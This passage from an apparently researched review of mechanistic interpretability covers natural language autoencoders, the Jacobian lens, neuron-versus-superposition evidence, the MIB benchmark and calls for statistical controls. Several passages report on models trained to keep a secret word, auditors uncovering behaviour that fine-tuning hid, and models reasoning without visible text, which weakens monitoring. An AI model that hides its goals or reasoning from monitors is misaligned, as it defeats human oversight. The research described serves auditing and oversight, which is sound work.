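Šekrst and Geld argue more broadly that reconstruction tests whether an explanation identifies an activation, and text can do that without describing it correctly, just as a shelf mark identifies a library book without describing its contents. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one of the NLAs that Anthropic had released, using its reconstructor as the judge. The true explanation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent alternatives that differed from it in a single false claim, it won 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points. That is about one and a half standard errors above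 chance, so the reconstructor may be unable to tell such explanations apart.

The sample was small (35 cases) and included only claims that could be checked against the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already called the reconstructor a weak judge of individual claims, so this result measures a known weakness. But the judge could compare each account with the real activation, an advantage that human readers don't have.

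Anthropic used NLAs in the safety audits of two Claude models before publishing the method. It released training code, ready-made NLAs for several open models, and a demonstration on Neuronpedia with the paper. About three weeks later, the code had 703 stars on GitHub, according to SourcePulse's *natural_language_autoencoders*. By September, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) had cited NLAs as one of two representative methods for describing activations in words, though it also noted that such descriptions can be incomplete or wrong.

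Other researchers tried the released NLAs on models the NLAs weren't trained for, as an auditor would usually need to do. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The explanations included the word at 14% to 27% of positions. A common objection to such methods is that the verbalizer may only be reconstructing the surrounding text. Here the text contained the hints but not the word, so the fair comparison is with someone who guesses the word from the hints. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping version and had an NLA describe the difference. This recovered the word for most of their models.

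Critical tests of NLAs therefore arrived within about five months, whereas the best-known negative results on SAEs came at least fifteen months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. Caveats still got lost. Anthropic's announcement warned that explanations can be wrong, but it carried the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", and Šekrst and Geld found that news sites repeated the talk of thoughts, which the technical paper had avoided.

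### The Jacobian lens, July to November

Two months later, Anthropic published a method that needs much less compute. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, now or later. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), is dated 6 July.

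The J-lens improves on the logit lens, an older technique that reads a middle layer's activation as if it came from the final layer. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the middle layer stores "basketball" in the first while the final layer stores it in the second. The logit lens reads the middle layer's second number as "basketball", so it misses what is stored in the first. The J-lens measures how a small change in each middle-layer number affects the final layer. Raising the first number raises the final layer's second number, so the J-lens reads the first number as "basketball".

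For each layer ℓ, the J-lens averages these effects into one matrix:

J = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)],

where h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and word position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts. On a single prompt, the effects would mix the model's general readiness to say a word with whatever that prompt happens to need. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by J, applies the model's usual output step, and looks at the highest-scoring words.

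Gurnee and colleagues both read words off Claude's activations and swapped them. Completing "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" requires the intermediate concept "France", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping that concept for another changed the model's answer. The team acknowledged that their lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and that its output is mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model.

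Some outsiders had examined the work before it came out. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), is based on discussions in May and June, when Anthropic was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* came from a researcher who had also received an advance draft, and whose team reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The team needed only 25 prompts, and a coding agent reproduced the experiments fairly well from the paper alone.

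The reviewer thought the swaps were the best evidence. If "France" worked only because it resembles "Paris", swapping the answer should work just as well as swapping the country. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the country worked significantly better, although on some Qwen prompts the two were about equal. The reviewer concluded that the J-lens was clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less clearly useful for confirming them, and wanted more data on false positives. Anthropic had also checked some J-lens results against NLAs, and the reviewer found their agreement somewhat reassuring but wasn't confident enough in NLAs to treat them as ground truth.

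So by early July there was causal evidence from Claude and a partial replication on another company's model, but little evidence that the J-lens beat simpler tools. A reader who commented on the review tested how well the J-lens and a method based on word counts could detect when a model had silently followed a hint, using a success criterion fixed in advance. The J-lens scored 0.746 and the word-count method scored 0.690, a difference too small to meet the criterion. AxBench had also found word counts surprisingly strong against SAE features.

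Neuronpedia hosted ready-made lenses for open models, so people could start at once. By mid-July, Elie had posted six experiments in *J-space, open models*, on questions such as when the structure forms during training and whether it transfers between models. An AI agent ran most of them. Elie warned readers that he wasn't an expert and that the designs might not make sense to one. He needed a paper, some computing time and an agent to take part, whereas Fujimura's cancer researchers had needed a manual and laboratory supplies to join their bandwagon.

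In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, posted on 4 September, Makwana (2026) used a Neuronpedia lens on a laptop to steer a small Qwen model. The steering worked well for simple behaviour, such as answering in capitals, but was brittle for behaviour that a few words can't capture.

The first revision, the R-lens, appeared on LessWrong between July and October and changed how the gradients are computed, to make early layers easier to read. The J++ lens followed in October. Ayonrinde and Lindsey explain that some word positions contribute very noisy gradients, which the original lens weights equally with the rest. Their version sorts activations into clusters, fits a matrix to each, and learns how much weight to give each cluster, mostly to discard the bad ones. On the team's own tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.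 This gave researchers who had used the original July lens a reason to repeat their studies.

By 28 November there were enough versions of the lens that mischief (2026) wrote a guide to them, *the logit lens zoo*. It points readers to a benchmark called WorkspaceBench and to a table from the MATS mentoring programme, headed "Which lens should I use?", that offers several options. Newcomers were thus looking up which lens to use less than five months after the lens was first published.

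### One circuit and its citations

While these tools spread, Cammarata was rereading the evidence that had led researchers away from single neurons. *Zoom In* had presented one circuit, the car detector feeding dog neurons, as a case of superposition. Cammarata found that circuit with Olah in 2019 and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In October 2026 he wrote that it was the only example they showed and the only one he ever saw. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with the right shape.

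Each paper that cited *Zoom In* for superposition made the idea look better supported, as citations did in Greenberg's muscle-disease literature, but the number of known circuits stayed at one. Unlike in Greenberg's case, there was no body of contrary results to ignore, because few people were looking. Once researchers believed that neurons were hopelessly mixed, they had good reason to work on decompositions instead, and so had fewer chances to discover that the example was wrong. The same trap appears in Zollman's models when everyone gives up on an option and stops collecting evidence about it.

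Cammarata also offers another explanation for the messy neurons in InceptionV1, which he blames on faults in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. When he retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He thinks most remaining mixtures come from neurons that begin to detect related things as training continues. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might have called it polysemantic.

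For language models, he sets his new estimates beside two results from 2023:

| Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's one-layer model, 2023 | Human score for interpretability, out of 14 | Median neuron: 0 |
| Model in OpenAI's automated study, 2023 | Share of neurons interpretable by the most generous measure | About 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Share of neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |
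| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Share with two related jobs | About 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Share not yet understood | About 2% to 4% |

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. A neuron that activates positively on legal texts and negatively on recipes would count as having two clean poles in 2026, but a rater in 2023 could have called it a mixture. The models, tools and raters also changed, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from the networks themselves. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing. He gives the figures mainly because early readers wanted a number. He also started the OpenAI project, so he is revising two of his own earlier conclusions.

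The essay doesn't rule out superposition in language models. *Toy Models* still shows that small networks can learn it, and some researchers at Anthropic continue to assume that language models use it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) begins from the premise that each neuron contributes to several features.

### Testing the neurons

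In January 2026, before the essay appeared, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used them to trace circuits. If a researcher can explain a behaviour with about as few neurons as SAE features, training an SAE for that purpose is harder to justify. Aryaman Arora and Zhengxuan Wu had led AxBench, so they were already sceptical of SAEs.

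On 10 November, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), the technical companion to his essay. They studied one open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that divides its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. They asked whether the model could do without most neuron activations, whether each neuron had only a few roles, and whether a short description could predict a neuron's behaviour.

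They first removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Bushnaq's objection to loss figures for SAEs applies to this seemingly small rise too. If doubling training compute lowers the loss by 0.1 near a loss of 3, as in the earlier invented example, a 2.9% rise undoes nearly one doubling, so the reduced model would perform like one trained with a little over half the compute.

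To find a neuron's roles, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouped its activations by those connections. Most neurons had one role or one dominant role. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, as Bricken and colleagues had pointed out about OpenAI's 2023 scoring.

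In a harder test, the model simulated a neuron's strong activations word by word from its description. Putting the simulated values back repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens. These results are good, and the tests are more demanding than most explanation scores for SAEs. The results hold best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are polysemantic.

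Two weeks later, Anthropic published a pair of posts on the same question. In the first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, although it looks like a typical polysemantic neuron when judged by its inputs. The automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention the name.

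Researchers used the J-lens to read the outputs of single neurons, and tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact the model recalled usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts, so a person could still follow how the model recalled the fact.

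Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons with other methods on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden. The detection results were roughly similar to those for SAEs in 2025, but neurons are already part of the model, so they need no extra training.

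### What the replies dispute

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's work on 14 November but argued that how readable neurons look depends on the prompts researchers test. People took up mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour that nobody expected, and ordinary text may contain very little of it.

The most detailed reply came two weeks later. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Goodfire's removal test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the team measured how many neurons it had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. The share fell with size in all four families of ordinary, "dense" models, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

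| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's figure of 7.8% also left out a shared expert that is always on. inneratom-ai reports that when that expert's neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the model sorts tokens among experts. The team hasn't tested for this in Goodfire's model and doesn't assume the result holds there.

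These numbers are compatible with the claim that most neurons have one function, because a neuron can be clear and still be one of 286,000 needed for a token. But they weaken the hope that clear neurons will make a whole model easy to understand. The two sides partly mean different things by "clean", and Cammarata's 90% claim, which would most directly settle the argument, has not yet been independently tested. inneratom-ai says a labelling study is next.

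### Anthropic changes its priorities

Cammarata thinks the outlook for understanding whole networks is far better than he had feared. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, which had pursued this goal longest, had shifted much of its effort over the past year. It had moved from trying to fully explain models' mechanisms towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind had announced a similar shift almost exactly a year earlier.

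Lindsey's main reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Incidents such as cyberattacks on real systems have also created a need for investigators who can work out why a model acted as it did. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text works well enough for Anthropic to build production monitors on it. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main defence.

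The change gives NLAs and lenses an advantage unrelated to the evidence on neurons. A monitoring team needs an answer quickly and in words, and may accept some errors if it can check the important cases another way. People outside Anthropic may copy the tools without that second check. If the largest teams also stop trying to explain whole networks, fewer people will be able to find out whether Cammarata is right.

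### Evidence for leaving and for returning

Researchers moved away from neurons because of one misread circuit, some toy networks, and their own failures to make sense of neurons in language models. The evidence for returning to neurons is already stronger. Arora and colleagues presented their results in 2026 at ICML, a major peer-reviewed conference. The Goodfire and Anthropic studies used different tests on different models, and even a critical reply found that the share of neurons needed fell as models grew in every dense model family it tested. Together, these results give broad support for using neurons as a basic unit of analysis, alongside SAEs or in place of them.

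The bolder claim, that networks are already clean, again depends on a small group. Cammarata helped write *Zoom In*, a later essay that retracts part of it, and Goodfire's companion paper. Tom McGrath, who also contributed to the companion paper, had been an invited commenter on *Toy Models*. People who know the old evidence well are well placed to find its faults, but these researchers aren't independent of each other.

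Shone and Dunlap's result is more independent, but it relies on the J-lens, which was less than five months old. The lens represents every direction as a ranked list of single words. If that makes mixed directions look simpler than they are, neurons will also look cleaner than they are. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens.

An outside labelling study could test the 90% figure directly. For comparison with the 2023 scores, it would need raters who don't know whether they are looking at a neuron or an SAE feature, results for whole neurons as well as poles, and examples from the full range of activations.

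## Attempts to write standards down, and the case for waiting

Outside researchers testing Cammarata's 90% figure would first have to decide what counts as one job for a neuron, because no agreed text defines it. Several groups have tried to replace such improvisation with written rules. Aaron Mueller, whose 2024 survey found that most studies devise their own evaluations, led the most detailed attempt, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with fixed tasks, models and scores for comparing methods. *MIB* describes any benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field".

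### MIB's tasks and scores

MIB has four tasks. Mueller and colleagues chose the indirect-object task and two-digit arithmetic because many researchers had already studied them. Methods that everyone develops on the same tasks may improve only on those tasks, so they also included two that few researchers had studied, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object and a set of school science questions called ARC. Each prompt comes with fixed alternative prompts that supply the replacement activations for patching, so researchers can't pick convenient ones. The five models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and one that the team trained to do the indirect-object task with a known circuit. Anyone can submit a method to two online leaderboards, which use test data that entrants never see.

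The first track compares ways of finding circuits. A method ranks the connections between a model's components by importance, and the benchmark keeps the top-ranked ones and patches the rest. The faithfulness of the resulting circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference between the right answer and the alternative prompt's answer, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component patched. A score of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does.

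Earlier papers had used scores like this for two purposes. Some researchers wanted the components that help a model answer correctly, while others wanted every component that affects the answer, including those that work against it. MIB therefore has two scores, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD). Both measure f at ten circuit sizes k, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so nobody has to pick one size:

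CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk.

Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.2 at nearly every size, and another's have a faithfulness of 1. The first method wins on CPR (about 1.2 against 1) because its circuits favour the right answer more than the full model does. But the second wins on CMD, where a lower score is better (0 against about 0.2), because its circuits behave like the model.

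The best method overall was EAP-IG-inputs. Exact activation patching needs a separate run for every connection, which is very slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, much as a saliency map does for pixels. EAP-IG-inputs improves the estimate by taking it in five steps, an idea borrowed from Integrated Gradients. Some of the results for the indirect-object task were:

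| Method | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) | Known circuit, ranking score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The last column is roughly the chance that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 small but did worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many. Information flow routes, a method that doesn't intervene on the model, matched the overall winner on the known circuit but barely beat a random ranking on Qwen.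 So the methods rank differently on the one model with a known circuit than on the ordinary models.

Methods also score better on MIB when they share its settings. On GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it replaced activations with those from alternative prompts and 0.29 when it replaced them with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the benchmark itself patches in activations from alternative prompts. Miller and colleagues had argued that the choice of replacement helps define the task, so the lower CMD reflects a better fit to MIB's task, not a generally better method.

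### Finding a variable

The second track tests whether a method can find a particular variable inside a model. Researchers write down an algorithm the model might use, such as adding two numbers by carrying the one, and a method proposes features that hold the carry. Suppose the prompt is 17 + 75, which needs a carry, and researchers copy the proposed features from a run on 21 + 34, which doesn't. If the features hold the carry and nothing else, the model should now answer 82 instead of 92. The score is the percentage of such swaps that change the output as the algorithm predicts. These are averages over layers for two variables:

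| Method | Position of the right answer, ARC: Gemma-2 / Llama-3.1 | Carry, addition: Gemma-2 / Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 76 / 74 | 56 / 54 |
| Selected single numbers from the activation | 63 / 69 | 42 / 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 54 / 55 | 42 / 38 |
| The whole activation | 43 / 47 | 27 / 35 |

DAS, the method at the centre of the 2023 dispute about patching "illusions", trains directions to make the swaps succeed. Geiger, who developed it with colleagues, was joint first author of MIB. As Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, DAS's win is unsurprising because it is the only method here that learns its features from the proposed algorithm. The SAE result is more informative, because SAE features did no better than the raw numbers they were supposed to improve on. Mueller and colleagues call those numbers "neurons", but for these tasks they took them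 from the residual stream. Cammarata and Goodfire studied hidden units inside the layers, so MIB doesn't support their case.

The carry scores are harder to interpret because all the methods may have missed the variable, or these models may not add by carrying the one. A benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations when nobody knows which algorithm the model uses.

MIB was adopted at least once, when BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* invited researchers to compete on it in May 2025. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two methods in the other track. The teams improved on the original results in both tracks, partly by combining several circuit-finding methods. That is a small number of entrants for a proposed common standard. The benchmark and the workshop also overlap in personnel,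 since four of the eight organisers listed for the following year's workshop co-wrote MIB (BlackboxNLP, 2026).

### Dead salmon

Some of the gains in the variable track came from mapping activations to features non-linearly. A flexible enough mapping can make the swaps succeed even on a network that doesn't use the algorithm, so a higher score may not mean a more accurate explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general defence against such results.

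The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis, which tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, found some that predicted the people's emotions. If 1,000 spots each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 will look significant even when there is no real effect.

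The paper repeats the demonstration on the language model BERT with random weights. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. A harder problem is that results can easily beat chance without beating a random network, as Zhang and Bowman had found with probes in 2018.

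The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives. In the simplest version, researchers run the same method on the trained network and on B copies with random weights. If r copies do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (r + 1) / (B + 1). If none of 20 copies does as well, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If three do, it is 4/21, or about 0.19, and the finding is weak.

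The paper acknowledges that beating a random network is a weak test, so it also lists closer comparisons. Researchers can randomise one block of the network, rotate a layer's activations at random, shuffle the labels or use a half-trained copy. Several of these need at most one extra run, so the extra work is a poor reason to leave them out.

Random networks can't help when several explanations fit equally well. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, and both are active. A circuit with either head alone is then perfectly faithful. Removing just one head doesn't change the answer, because the other takes over, as the backup heads do in the indirect-object circuit.

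The paper describes this formally. An explanation e predicts the answers to a set of questions q about a network, such as what happens if a given head is removed. Its error is

L(e) = E[D(true answer to q, e's answer to q)],

where D measures how far apart two answers are and E averages over the questions. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error. If the only question is whether a circuit gives the right answer on its own, the two-head example has two such candidates, and researchers should report both. In other cases richer questions may single out one explanation, for example what happens when a component gets its activation from another input instead of being removed.

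Nobody yet knows which of the field's usual questions have unique answers, and the paper leaves that to future research. It also asks researchers to report comparisons with random or altered networks, the uncertainty of each result, and whether a claim is descriptive or causal. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) similarly ask researchers to list the assumptions behind a causal claim and explain what would change if one failed. They audited ten papers, and two people then checked a sample of 30 and found no section devoted to such assumptions. The exact counts of other faults depended on the coding rules, and Lin and Liu had hand-picked the first ten papers, so the audit shows that the omission is common but not how common.

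### A place to keep the corrections

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a 2026 paper by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues at the ACL's annual conference, focuses more on what happens after publication. Its main example is a pair of peer-reviewed papers, by Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024, that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks learn to combine rearrangements of objects. In 2025, a third paper found that each was partly right and that the two could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

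Reviewers had approved both accounts, so a reader couldn't tell from peer review alone which to trust. But about a year after the second paper, other researchers settled the matter without any auditing system. The example is better evidence that the field is slow to correct errors than that it can't correct them.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where anyone could add a replication, a failed attempt or a comment to a published result at any time. Such material is now scattered across Discord servers, social media and private messages, and some of it gets deleted. Users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines that stay open to revision, as on Wikipedia, and experts would check them. The proposed system would also record which experiments and earlier claims each claim depends on. This record could have helped with research on superposition by showing that the evidence from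 trained networks traced back to a single car circuit.

Under the paper's sample guidelines, which are mostly familiar, researchers should run a method on random models, report unfavourable cases, repeat patching with several kinds of prompt, and check whether an SAE feature misses examples it should detect. As a precedent, Lan and colleagues cite the minimum reporting rules that biologists published for microarray experiments in 2001. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and that nobody should rely on an auditing system until people have tested it. The 2018 check for saliency maps supports this caution, since it became routine before researchers had worked out what passing it meant.

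The platform would also need active users, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would be less useful without them. Distill closed because its volunteers had burned out. Writing a careful replication takes weeks, and the paper doesn't explain how a doctoral student would get credit for one that no journal publishes.

### Claims that can fail, and claims that are useful

Two other position papers from 2026 set out criteria for the claims themselves. Lee and colleagues ask that claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man. A neuron that chooses masculine Spanish words might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be grammar. Tests on similar text can't distinguish these explanations, because both make the same predictions there. Researchers have to try sentences that separate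 the two, such as one about a man who isn't a doctor.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to judge work by the decisions it makes possible outside interpretability. They grade a paper on how concretely it describes an action and how well it tests that action. Their checklist includes outperforming prompting and fine-tuning, working across random seeds and leaving the model's other abilities intact. At a 2025 workshop on the same subject, 21.8% of submitted papers were marked as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. That figure is hard to interpret, because one reviewer's objection was enough for a paper to be counted and the researchers who submitted papers had chosen a workshop with "actionable" in its name.

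Many of the same people wrote these papers, so the movement is narrower than it looks. Fazl Barez co-wrote the papers by Lan, Lee and Orgad and their colleagues, and is joint first author of the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. He also co-wrote two of the four sources the survey cites to show that recent work calls for higher standards. There is nothing improper in this, and other groups have made similar demands, but a reader who counts papers will overestimate the number of independent sources, as in Greenberg's citation network. The survey also adds its own evaluation framework with five dimensions, so researchers who want a written standard now have several to choose from.

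### What the workshops ask for

Workshop organisers can more easily turn advice into requirements because they write the calls for papers and set the terms of review. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) at ICML was the first academic workshop on the subject, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024). Its organisers welcomed "rigorous negative results" and asked for cases where interpretability beats strong baselines such as fine-tuning in a "fair fight". They wrote that good techniques ideally intervene on the model or are otherwise faithful to its internal mechanisms.

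None of this was compulsory. The call listed originality, technical strength and relevance as the review criteria, so a paper could leave out baselines and causal tests and still meet all three. Rewarding originality also puts replications at a disadvantage. Still, the workshop gave its third prize to a paper on statistical tests for circuits, which the dead salmon paper describes as the closest earlier work to its own approach.

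The same call is direct evidence of how SAEs became the default. The organisers were "particularly excited" to see work that built on SAEs, and planned a tutorial on TransformerLens. Their enthusiasm came before the method's best-known success, the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic published nine days after submissions opened.

Later announcements from this series were even more open. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS invited papers that "convincingly argue for why they further the field", and the organisers' August reminder promised an expansive view of what that could mean. They sought reviewers who had written a mechanistic interpretability paper. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2026) welcomed work at any stage. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that the 2025 meeting drew over 600 people and that they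 planned the 2026 programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious research.

Other workshops were more specific. The Actionable Interpretability Workshop (2025) listed comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning among its topics. ACL's *1st Workshop on the Interplay of Model Behavior and Model Internals* had a "Lessons Learned" track for negative or inconclusive experiments.

BlackboxNLP went furthest in 2026 with a special track for reproducing established results. Its organisers encouraged authors to use controls such as random baselines, report effect sizes, and test results on other datasets and models, because popular methods can produce plausible explanations for random networks. They also acknowledged that reproductions are usually hard to publish. The track did not require these practices, and the advice did not extend to main-track papers presenting new methods, where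 a control would be most useful.

### The case for waiting

Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic think a young field should be wary of fixed measures. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024), they point out that many sciences began with things people saw. The discovery of cells was qualitative, and it led to counting white blood cells in cancer research only decades later. Measurements can help researchers decide between two known theories, but not come up with a third. A physicist in the 1800s who compared explanations for the Sun's heat would have missed nuclear physics, however good the measurements were.

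They also argue that a single number hides most of what is in the data. Anscombe's quartet, a standard example from statistics, consists of four sets of points with the same averages, spread and correlation but very different shapes. Researchers may also measure something carefully and never check that it tracks the property they care about. Olah and Jermyn report that their own team tried a new penalty for training SAEs that improved the summary figures, but the features were worse when people looked at them.

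The history of SAEs has strengthened this argument since Olah and Jermyn made it. Researchers began using "loss recovered", automated explanation scores and two of SAEBench's metrics before establishing what they measured. If a conference had made one of them compulsory in 2024, it would have been harder to abandon.

Olah and Jermyn judge work without such numbers by looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern too intricate to be noise or to come from the measuring method. The cells Robert Hooke drew from his microscope pass this test even if he ignored a hundred dull specimens. The weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1 also pass. Some saliency maps fail because their structure comes from the photograph. Olah and Jermyn admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

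The car circuit shows a limit of the test. Nobody thinks the weights from the car detector to the dog neurons were noise, but Olah and Cammarata misread what they were for. A signal of structure can show that something needs explaining, but not which explanation is right. For the curve detectors, the same team went further and replaced the neurons with handmade ones that followed its explanation.

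Potts accepts much of this but still objects that, without benchmarks, attention goes to groups that are already famous. He started out in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky presented Minimalism in 1995 as a "program" and not yet a theory, and it is still a program more than 30 years later. Potts grants that benchmarks can tempt people to polish old ideas, so he proposes making many cheap benchmarks. His group built AxBench in a few months for very little money, and he thinks Anthropic could produce a new variant every week without noticing the cost. He admits to some sour grapes about Anthropic's influence.

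Anthropic's Jacobian lens supports his view, since outsiders were experimenting with it within days, when there was little evidence that it beat simpler tools. But a benchmark doesn't guarantee attention either. Although MIB's leaderboards were open to everyone, its shared task attracted only a few teams.

Furman, writing on LessWrong, doubts that benchmarks can do for interpretability what they do for the rest of machine learning. An image classifier built on a bad idea gets a low score, so researchers can be careless about statistics and still make progress. No comparable score measures whether researchers have understood a network. As a warning, Furman cites a study that applied standard neuroscience tools to a simple computer chip whose design was fully known. The analysis produced plausible explanations that missed how the chip worked. Researchers therefore have to ask, for each result,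 how they might be fooling themselves and which test would reveal it.

One reply suggested testing methods on models with known circuits, as MIB does with its fifth model. Furman supports such work but argues that people don't know which algorithm a normally trained model has learned, and that a model forced to learn a particular algorithm may not resemble a normal one. MIB's results are consistent with that worry, because exact patching came first on GPT-2 small but did worse than chance on the known circuit.

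Olah and Jermyn's argument is therefore much stronger against compulsory scores than against compulsory checks. A leaderboard fixes in advance what counts as progress, whereas a comparison with a random network leaves researchers free to study whatever they like. The dead salmon paper exempts exploratory work, and Orgad and colleagues call such work imperative for the field. But later work usually treats exploratory results as established. *Zoom In* described its claims as speculative, and within a few years other researchers were citing its car circuit as a reason to stop studying neurons. A workable rule might exempt the first report of a result and require checks from anyone who later uses it to justify a method.

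## What regulators and formal standards bodies have taken up

A legislature can compel companies to run controls, whereas workshop organisers can only encourage researchers to run them. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to document how some AI systems work and gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but its main provisions on explanation don't name any method. SHAP and LIME, attribution methods from the 2010s, reached regulated industries mostly through official guidance and firms' own choices.

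### What the AI Act requires

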